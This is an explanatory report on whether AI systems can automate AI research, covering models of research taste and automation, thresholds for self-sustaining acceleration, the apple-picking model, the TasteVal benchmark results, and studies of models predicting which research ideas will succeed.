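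The last row of the table covers a shortcut AI developers might try, which is to train a model on every textbook, laboratory log and expert interview they can get. Sourbut expects a real but limited gain, partly because much of what experienced researchers know is never written down. An AI could also think for much longer about each experiment, but Sourbut expects sharply diminishing returns. The AI's most promising advantage may be that its copies can directly share what they observe, while human experts have to explain it to each other.

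If Sourbut is right, the objection separates labor from taste too sharply, since cheap labor also provides practice. But labor provides practice only when it leads to more experiments. A company short of computing power can't build much taste by adding workers, and the results of one experiment can't guide the choice of others running at the same time.

### A forecast without taste

Kwa, whose doubts about the AI Futures Model included the idea that coding and taste lie on one continuum, built a simpler model on that assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes it. It has 8 parameters, and its main equation is

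d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labor, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labor. As effective compute grows, *f* approaches 1 without reaching it. Kwa estimated that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026.

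The model has no taste term because Kwa regards early research taste as a continuation of the planning that coders already do, and leaves out superhuman taste. Even so, in the median simulation AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Much of that increase comes from growth in compute. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, 99% automation multiplies labor by 100 but research output by only about 2.6.

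The model can't forecast how fast AI would improve after it surpasses human researchers, and it can't produce a taste-only singularity. The algebra shows why. When *f* is close to 1, the labor multiplier 1/(1 − *f*) grows as a power of effective compute, with an exponent Kwa calls *v*. If compute and the number of people stay fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to

*S*^(*vα* − *β*)

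This condition has the same form as the one for a taste-only singularity, with *vα* in place of *m*. But in Kwa's ranges *vα* is at most about 0.23 and *β* is at least 0.3, so growth always slows without additional people or chips. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate its own development without more people or chips has to assume a stronger effect than this kind of automation. In the AI Futures Model, that effect comes mostly from taste.

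The objection's strength depends a lot on whether Kwa's continuum is real. If 10% of research consisted of choices that AI could never make well, the labor multiplier could not exceed 10, and automation would raise research output by only about 1.6 times.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people and training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, and their calculation goes roughly like this:

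1. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a new model's ECI by about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.
2. Efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. That suggests research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady.
3. So the extra 4.5 points must at least double research effort. This works out at 0.154 per ECI point, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

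They then estimate the actual figure. In a survey for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points over roughly the period in which AI went from little clear benefit to that fourfold gain. This works out to about 0.09 per point, well short of the threshold. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by 48%, short of the 100% needed.

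Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 0.07, below the 0.09 figure. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. In a summary of the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

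Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason human labor could remain a bottleneck, but they leave modeling it to future work. They do model what happens if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI knows how to improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. If improving the other step takes judgment that AI lacks, the acceleration stops at that doubling.

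Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, is skeptical of the same survey figure. The essay takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings. It estimates that algorithmic progress is proportional to

labor speed^0.55 × compute^0.45

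and that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. Employees who worked four times faster would then make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster and AI progress as a whole 1.75 times faster. To double overall progress, they would have to work about 5.3 times faster. The essay puts the equivalent figure for the AI Futures Model at about 8, and notes that a statement by Anthropic implies about 40.

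Those answers differ so much partly because nobody knows the exponent on labor. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the required speedup at about 21 for an exponent of 0.3 and 3.7 for 0.7. It guessed that the actual speedup at Anthropic was about 1.55, enough to make overall progress roughly 18% faster. Combining that guess and the formula with the 16-point gain in ECI gives about 0.015 per point, a tenth of the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. Even a true fourfold speedup would give only about 0.05.

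By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do at least 81% of researchers' work to make them 5.3 times faster just by taking work off their hands. If researchers spend more than a fifth of their time on judgment, AI can't reach that speedup through execution alone.

### Picking apples

All these models describe the state of technology with a single number for efficiency, so a gain from a deep idea counts the same as an equal gain from fine-tuning. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, keep the two apart. In their model, possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. AI agents pick quickly but can reach only the lowest ones, a share *h* of the total. The share of apples still on the tree is

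*h* × e^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*px*)

where *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *p* and *q* are how fast each finds unpicked apples. The first part covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

In an invented example, agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money. With *p* set at 1 per million dollars, the shares picked are:

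| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| $500,000 | 39% | 37% | 45% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% | 66% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% | 88% |

The best plan is to spend about the first $200,000 on agents and the rest on people. Agents far outperform people on a small budget, but doubling the agents' budget from $1 million to $2 million adds almost nothing, because they have already picked the apples they can reach. So even where one agent is worth as much as one researcher, a second agent adds much less than a second researcher would.

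This scarcity differs from the one in the AI Futures Model, where poor taste lowers the value of each experiment and a company can partly make up for it by running more. In the apple-picking model, some ideas stay out of reach however many trials the agents run. New agents therefore bring a jump in progress that soon fades, until a better AI model puts more ideas within reach and brings another jump.

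Cunningham and Shetty find examples of high and low apples in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One high apple is Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's weights during training. It came from original research, cut training time by 21%, and later spread to much larger models. AI systems' contributions included replacing slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%, and merging two operations on the chip, which saved about 0.9%.

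METR (2026) tested the idea by letting six models work on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 on each run over five days. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The best agents improved training speed by about 1 to 1.5%. People became the better value once spending reached somewhere between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different settings of the same few options. The competition's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked some of them, including a faster way of loading data.

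The apple-picking model predicts this leveling off, but the dollar figures are uncertain. If 1% of improvement costs $1,000 of human labor, the break-even point for Claude Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the break-even point rises to $14,400. Stronger models have since replaced all six. One of the human contributors gave some support to the objection, saying that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

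Cunningham and Shetty's argument risks circularity because they define a low apple as whatever an agent can pick. Their model needs a measure of an idea's depth that doesn't depend on who found it. Jaffe and Sherburn offer one, having sorted 540 experiments proposed by 18 AI models into four classes by originality. A "tuned" experiment follows a known recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts without changing them, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, modified experiments made up at most 1 in 30 of any model's proposals. Newer models therefore do seem to be proposing more original experiments, at least among those they choose to submit, though an original experiment can still be a bad one.

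A longer reach could become self-sustaining, because some of the improvements that agents find go into building better agents. Suppose one generation of agents reaches slightly higher than the last. If the ideas newly within reach raise the next generation's reach by a larger amount, the gains grow with each generation; otherwise they shrink. The outcome depends on how many useful ideas lie just above the current reach. Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are plenty in areas with quick feedback, such as finding better ways to prompt a model, and fewer in pretraining, where testing an idea at full scale takes a long time.

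The model leaves out a lot, including two effects that would make agents more valuable than the table shows. In practice, agents help people work faster, and human discoveries sometimes create new low apples for agents to pick.

### What would tell the models apart

Some of these models make different predictions about what happens when the AI stays the same and its circumstances change:

| Change | Apple-picking | Taste as a stock | AI Futures Model |
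|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the budget on the same problem | progress levels off | choices improve with practice | progress continues, but ideas get harder to find |
| Detailed records of past experiments in the field | fewer repeated attempts | choices improve | little change in taste |
| A move to an unfamiliar field | a fresh supply of easy ideas | choices get worse | no change in taste |

One long-running project shows why the results may be hard to interpret. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) followed an agent trying to improve an image classifier. Four of its first six ideas worked, adding an average of 5.7 percentage points each. Five of the next seven worked but added only 0.3 points each, and only 6 of the next 29 worked, adding less than 0.2. The agent got past this plateau only after it gained access to published research and could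 select and adapt ideas from it.

The falling hit rate looks as if the agent was running out of easy ideas, but its intuitions could also have gone stale. Reading the literature might have helped it find harder ideas or refreshed its taste. Sourbut's model predicts that the benefit of reading will fade as the work moves on, so the useful evidence would be the agent's hit rate over the next hundred ideas.

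METR's *Q* (2026) used public records up to August 2026 to check whether discoveries had started coming faster across whole fields. Discovery of software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up. The cURL project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, but METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the NanoGPT speedrun and a chess program.

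This pattern would make sense if old software still held many easy discoveries and heavily optimized algorithms had few left. But METR gives other possible explanations. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms, and AI companies may be keeping their best algorithmic discoveries secret.

Some of the mathematical discoveries were hard by human standards. METR lists three problems from well-known collections that AI helped solve in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on a 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. Alpöge, working with the model Claude Fable, found a counterexample to it in dimensions three and above. So AI may be able to solve much harder problems in some fields than in others. But mathematicians had already identified all three problems as worth solving, so these successes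 are little evidence of how well AI chooses problems.

The timing of discoveries after a new AI model comes out would be more informative. The apple-picking model predicts a burst of discoveries that dies down while that AI model is still the best available. If taste or automation speeds up research for longer, the rate of discovery should stay high. Companies release AI models so often that the bursts would overlap. Researchers could avoid this by keeping one AI model on the same problem for several months and tracking its hit rate.

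## How a controlled test measures experimental taste

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure a model's judgment separately from its execution, in runs that take days. They supply the problem themselves, so the test covers only experimental taste. Following one model's hit rate would take months and still mix judgment with execution. TasteVal's early results influenced the AI Futures Project's August update.

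### Separating the researcher from the coder

The tested model plays the Researcher, which proposes experiments and reads reports about them but runs no experiment code. A second AI agent, the Coder, does the execution. The Coder is the same in every run: Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Human experts direct it too, and it doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote its instructions. Each experiment goes through these steps:

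1. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. It can be a training run, but also an analysis of the data.
2. An AI monitor checks the description. It rejects descriptions that contain code, and ones so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
3. The Coder carries out the experiment exactly as described and scores the result.
4. The Coder writes a report on what happened, with no conclusions or suggestions. A second monitor sends the report back if it contains any.
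5. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to do next.

An instruction like "remove near-duplicates" would probably be too vague to pass the second step.

A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Only hours when the chip is working count toward the 40, so time the Researcher spends thinking does not. After an experiment, the Researcher sees a score on one set of data. The final result depends on scores on a second set, which are never shown to the Researcher.

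Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they give an example. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is raw web text, full of menus, cookie notices and spam. The score is the model's average prediction error, and every language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to repeat more than four times. The Researcher has to decide whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and how strictly to filter the Mandarin. Testing each choice takes computing time, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

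The test compared 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, with 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because the best of three typical researchers should be about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Under the spread of taste that the AI Futures Model assumes, that researcher would have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste.

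### From scores to a compute multiplier

TasteVal reports taste as a compute multiplier, the experiment compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. Suppose the best expert on a task needs 40 hours of compute to reach a score of 0.80, and a model needs 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the best score that both reached. Suppose a model ends at 0.60 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.60 after 10 hours. The multiplier is then 10/40, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 3 hours to match what it achieved in 40.

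This doesn't work for models far from the experts' level. A very weak model may never match an expert's first attempt, and a very strong one passes the expert's best score early, leaving no higher expert score to compare it with. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in time. They then multiply the ratios between references to compare each model with the experts. If a model needs half the compute that the Opus 5.0 reference needs, and that reference needs half of what the experts need, the model's multiplier is 4. Since the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks, they estimate it separately for each task.

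### What the models scored

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 times the expert baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The last column below shows the quality of the final result, regardless of compute used, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
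| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ tenfold or more between tasks. Eight different tasks could have given quite different multipliers, but they would probably have moved all the models up or down together, so the trend is more reliable than any single multiplier.

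Until December 2025, the multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2. At the old pace, the best model in the autumn of 2026 would have had a multiplier below 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn refitted the trend in many ways, including one that compares every model directly with the experts. The typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The break is a little less certain, because it disappeared in 18% of their resampled data sets when they dropped the two newest models.

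Final scores tell a calmer story. They have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear change in December 2025.

### Why small gains in score save so much compute

Both trends can hold because learning curves flatten. Late in a project, doubling the compute improves the result only slightly, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of compute.

In an invented example, an expert's score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, and a model is always 0.1 ahead:

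| Expert's learning curve | Expert's score at 10, 20 and 40 hours | Model's final score | Hours the model needs to reach 1.0 | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (0.3 per doubling) | 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | 1.1 | 32 | 1.3 |
| Flat (0.1 per doubling) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.1 | 20 | 2 |
| Very flat (0.05 per doubling) | 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 | 4 |

In general, if the model leads by *d* and each doubling of compute adds *g*, the multiplier is

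2^(*d*/*g*)

Opus 5.5's lead of 0.14 and multiplier of 2.3 would fit a curve that rises by about 0.12 with each doubling. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over very different tasks.

Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may therefore come from where the models are on the experts' curves, since the same gain in score now saves much more compute than it used to. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose by 0.31 and the multiplier by a factor of 1.7. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the score rose by only 0.13, but the multiplier rose by a factor of 2.7.

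Flat curves can't be the whole explanation. Even if every run stops after 10 hours, when plenty of easy improvements should remain, Opus 5.5's multiplier is between 2.0 and 2.4, so the model is also faster early in a run. But the doubling time since December gets longer with a smaller budget, as one would expect if flat curves explain some of the trend.

The compute multiplier is the more useful number for a company short of computing power. But where doubling the compute would improve the result by only 0.12, needing half as much compute is a smaller achievement than it sounds.

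### What the experts still did better

Some of the experts' habits were better than the models'. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

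Skipping this check can waste hours of work. If a researcher tries 20 useless changes once each, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 20 will look nearly two points better than it is. The researcher may then spend the next ten hours building on it. Opus 5.5 beat the experts anyway, but Jaffe and Sherburn had deliberately chosen tasks with little noise in the scoring. In noisier research, the experts' caution would probably help more.

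Experts also tended to change one thing at a time, and they proposed about twice as many experiments per run as Opus 5.5 (49 against 24). Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment, and it rarely stopped an experiment early unless the code had a bug. The experts canceled about five experiments per run, and Opus 5.5 canceled fewer than two. The experts also monitored the Coder more closely. Experts and models could both ask another AI agent about the Coder's progress. The typical expert asked 28 questions per run, while nearly a third of the model runs included none.

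Older models' main weakness was that they struggled to get much beyond their first working solution and mostly tried different settings for it. Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### No invented methods

Jaffe and Sherburn classified each of the 540 model submissions as tuned, composed, modified or invented. An invented experiment had to have at least one structural part that doesn't exist in the literature, and none of the 540 did. To check whether the models were producing original ideas and then dropping them, the researchers labeled about 1,600 more experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and again found no inventions.

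These labels can't show whether the models are less inventive than experts, so they are weak evidence for the objection that AI lacks taste. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were labeled tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. The tasks apparently reward a good combination of known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop and test a new method. The labels also came from an AI model, Fable 5.0, which could have missed an obscure precedent or been too strict.

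The labels show that combining methods matters. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were labeled "tuned," while most from stronger runs were labeled "composed."

### Thinking longer and predicting results

A model can improve its choices by thinking more between experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. Thinking uses no experiment compute, so in this case cheap AI labor replaced some of the trials. Some poor choices may simply be hasty, so copies with poor judgment won't necessarily go on choosing badly, contrary to the objection's assumption.

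Jaffe and Sherburn then tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, and listed conditions under which it would stop an experiment. On six of the tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort and cost 53% more. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be due to chance. It was also smaller than the gain from raising effort from low to maximum, which fits Sourbut's expectation that extra thinking brings diminishing returns.

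A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. For each prediction, they saw the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the experiments before it. The test divides each error by the average change between scores earlier in the run. If scores had changed by an average of 0.04 from one experiment to the next and a prediction was off by 0.02, the scaled error is 0.5.

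Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The researchers estimated this minimum by running 24 experiments nine times each. The best models' error is now about halfway between 0.608 and the minimum.

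But the error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.04 while the compute multiplier rose eightfold, from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5. Better prediction of scores therefore probably explains little of the rise in the multiplier. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

### When nobody supplies the score

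The instructions for every TasteVal task explain how the Researcher's work will be scored. In real research, people often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without this information. The Researcher knows that its submission will be scored but not how, and it gets no validation scores.

| Model | Multiplier with the scoring rule | Multiplier without it |
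|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Hiding the rule roughly halved both multipliers, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt these versions. They would presumably have done worse too, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 compares with an expert in the same position.

In almost every run, both models built their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is a research decision, and the newer model seems better at it. But the gap between the two models was already about eightfold in the ordinary version, so the version with the hidden test adds little evidence that this skill is improving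 faster than other research skills.

### Taste or metric optimization

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model can raise a given number. Many people would call this optimization and reserve the word "taste" for knowing which number is worth raising. The results give the objection some support, since nobody invented anything, the multipliers fell when the number was hidden, and Jaffe and Sherburn themselves attribute the models' progress to "shallow and moderate optimization".

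On the other hand, a researcher with 40 hours of computing has to decide what to test first, how small a test can be and when a result is convincing. These are decisions about experiments, and the models made little progress by just adjusting settings. The skills are close to what *TastyBench* calls tactical taste, and that paper also describes taste as multiplying the value of compute. So "experimental taste" is a fair name for what TasteVal measures, and "research taste" would be too broad.

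Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe the finding as a rapid improvement in AI's ability to direct its own research. This overstates the result, because a TasteVal model never decides what to research. They make a sounder point when they call AI research a much cleaner field than their own, the study of politics, where a question has no score.

TasteVal is clean even by the standards of AI research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and everything runs on one chip, while leading companies run many large experiments in parallel. The Researcher also doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. These conditions could make the models look better than they would at a real company. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own tasks at an average of 7.5 on a 16-factor scale of messiness, against about 3.7 for an earlier set of tasks from METR. But they say the factors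 their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

The set-up could also hold back either the experts or the models. Experts may be used to writing their own code, and the monitor rejected nearly six of their proposals per run, mostly for being too vague. These rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. Opus 4.8, the only model that also did the tasks without a separate Coder, had a multiplier of 0.80 without it and 0.84 with it, which is no real difference. Agents might do better with more elaborate tools or with as much money per run as the experts cost.

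In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, people soon became better value than AI agents. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot results against cost, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that many people had already put a lot of effort into the speedrun, while every TasteVal task was new and probably still had plenty of easy improvements, like a full tree in the apple-picking model.

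METR also complains that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. TasteVal's experts worked longer, for a median of 67 hours, but that is still less than two working weeks. The experts' results varied a lot, and Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear sign that they would have overtaken the models with more computing time.

### Putting the trend into forecasts

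Jaffe and Sherburn also inserted their trend into two forecasting models. They call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Both forecasting models relate taste to general capability rather than to time, so they first compared the multiplier with the AI models' ECI scores. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points since.

In the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's August settings imply a doubling of taste about every 8 points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 changes the results a great deal:

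| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid 2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The data don't rule out the old setting, though. The 95% interval for the 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so it includes 8. Scaling the exponent *m* of about 0.38 that Kokotajlo's estimates implied, and keeping *β* at 0.315, gives a rough idea of how much depends on this number:

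| ECI points per doubling of taste | Implied *m* | Each doubling of taste takes |
|---|---|---|
| 15.7 (before GPT-5.2) | 0.19 | 54% longer than the last |
| 8.8 (slow end of the interval) | 0.35 | 6% less time |
| 8 (Kokotajlo's settings) | 0.38 | 11% less time |
| 4.6 (TasteVal trend) | 0.66 | 30% less time |
| 3.1 (fast end of the interval) | 0.98 | 38% less time |

The exercise assumes that the fast trend, which is based on less than a year of data, will continue until superintelligence. It also assumes that taste will improve as quickly in large, parallel, noisy research as it does on one chip with quick scoring, and that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, above all problem choice, will improve just as fast. The last assumption looks the weakest, because feedback on problem choice comes much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if problem choice lags.

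Treating the compute multiplier as taste is also a problem because a model could get a TasteVal multiplier of 2 either by doubling taste or by halving the compute that every experiment needs. In the AI Futures Model, halving the compute helps much less than doubling taste. Opus 5.5 proposed fewer experiments than the experts, which might suggest that it got more out of each one, but the counts are hard to compare because models tend to bundle training runs. The 88% figure is too high if much of the saving comes from using less compute per experiment.

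The other forecasting model is the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who left taste for later work. Their threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration was 0.154 per ECI point. Better taste helps to reach it by making the same experiment compute go further. A doubling every 4.6 points works out at

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

per point. That is almost the whole requirement, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If this share is one half, taste contributes about 0.075, and more capable AI researchers have to provide the rest.

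The return to researcher quality, *γ* (gamma), measures how much more research a better AI gets done with the same computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that progress sustains itself if *γ* is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above that threshold.

This second result holds only for a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, only values in the upper half of the range for *γ* are enough. If experiments take more than about 30% of that company's spending, no value in the range is enough.

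## Whether models can predict which ideas will work

Forecasting results is part of experimental taste, since a good forecast can make a trial unnecessary or show which of several ideas to test first. The judge in the earlier examples was in effect making such forecasts.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are improving only slowly at predicting the exact scores of experiments. Choosing between ideas takes less precision, because a laboratory only needs to know which will do better. But to skip trials altogether, it also needs to know which forecasts to trust.

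### Recognizing results in neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success on BrainBench, a test it introduced. Each question shows two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with the result changed, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. Language models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Even the people who rated themselves most expert on a question reached only 66.2%.

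Memorization doesn't seem to explain the models' scores, since the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. They did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

Still, BrainBench is easier than real forecasting, because the true result is among the options. Wen and colleagues note that even a small fine-tuned model (one given further training on examples) scores over 80% on it. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled, which suggests that a high score doesn't require reasoning about an experiment as a scientist would.

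A model that can recognize a result may still be unable to predict it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the strongest models matched the finished curves of AI training runs to the settings that produced them 82 to 86% of the time. When the matching relied on the models' own forecasts of the curves, accuracy fell to about chance.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real forecasting, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14 to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%, but the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered hard to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated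 the question. The experts, unlike the models, could therefore have identified some experiments that were hardly worth running. This problem may be specific to open questions, since BrainBench's models were more accurate when they were more confident. The models tested in *SciPredict* are also now about a year old.

### Picking the better of two AI ideas

Wen and colleagues gave models a choice much like the one a laboratory faces. A model reads a research goal, descriptions of two ideas and a list of benchmarks, then predicts which idea will do better on more of the benchmarks. The goal might be to get around a chatbot's safety training, and the ideas would be two methods of doing so.

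They built the pairs from papers at AI conferences:

- A language model extracted the ideas and results, leaving the results out of the descriptions.
- Both results in a pair had to come from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different experimental conditions.
- They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
- Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

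This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training cutoff, so that the answers would not be in its training data. The system could search for related papers, but only ones published before the cutoff.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's score to 77%. The test counted an answer as correct only if the model still gave it when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

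On 45 pairs of methods from language research, a majority vote of five human specialists picked the better method in only 22 (48.9%), while the trained system did so in 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the gap could be luck. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the pairs came from a subset chosen to be difficult. Still, if five specialists together can't reliably tell which of two methods works better, an AI system doesn't need especially good judgment to match them.

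The cleanest test used 35 unpublished ideas that had each taken researchers over 100 hours to carry out. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system picked the better one in 21 of them, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. And if most of the new ideas did worse than the existing methods, always picking the existing method would have scored well too.

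Much smaller models can also learn this task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip, from 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without fine-tuning. Mule and colleagues also required the model to give the same answer when the two ideas were swapped. They note that random guessing then scores only 25%, so the 52% from GPT-4.1 may reflect some real knowledge.

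The skill transferred only partly. On leaderboards outside language research, such as those for speech synthesis and molecular properties, the same small model scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. Versions trained to reason before answering reached up to 49% on those leaderboards and up to 67% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues built. The version that transferred best often gave shallow reasons, such as one idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods do usually beat older ones on a leaderboard, but a laboratory can't use that pattern to choose among ideas that are all new.

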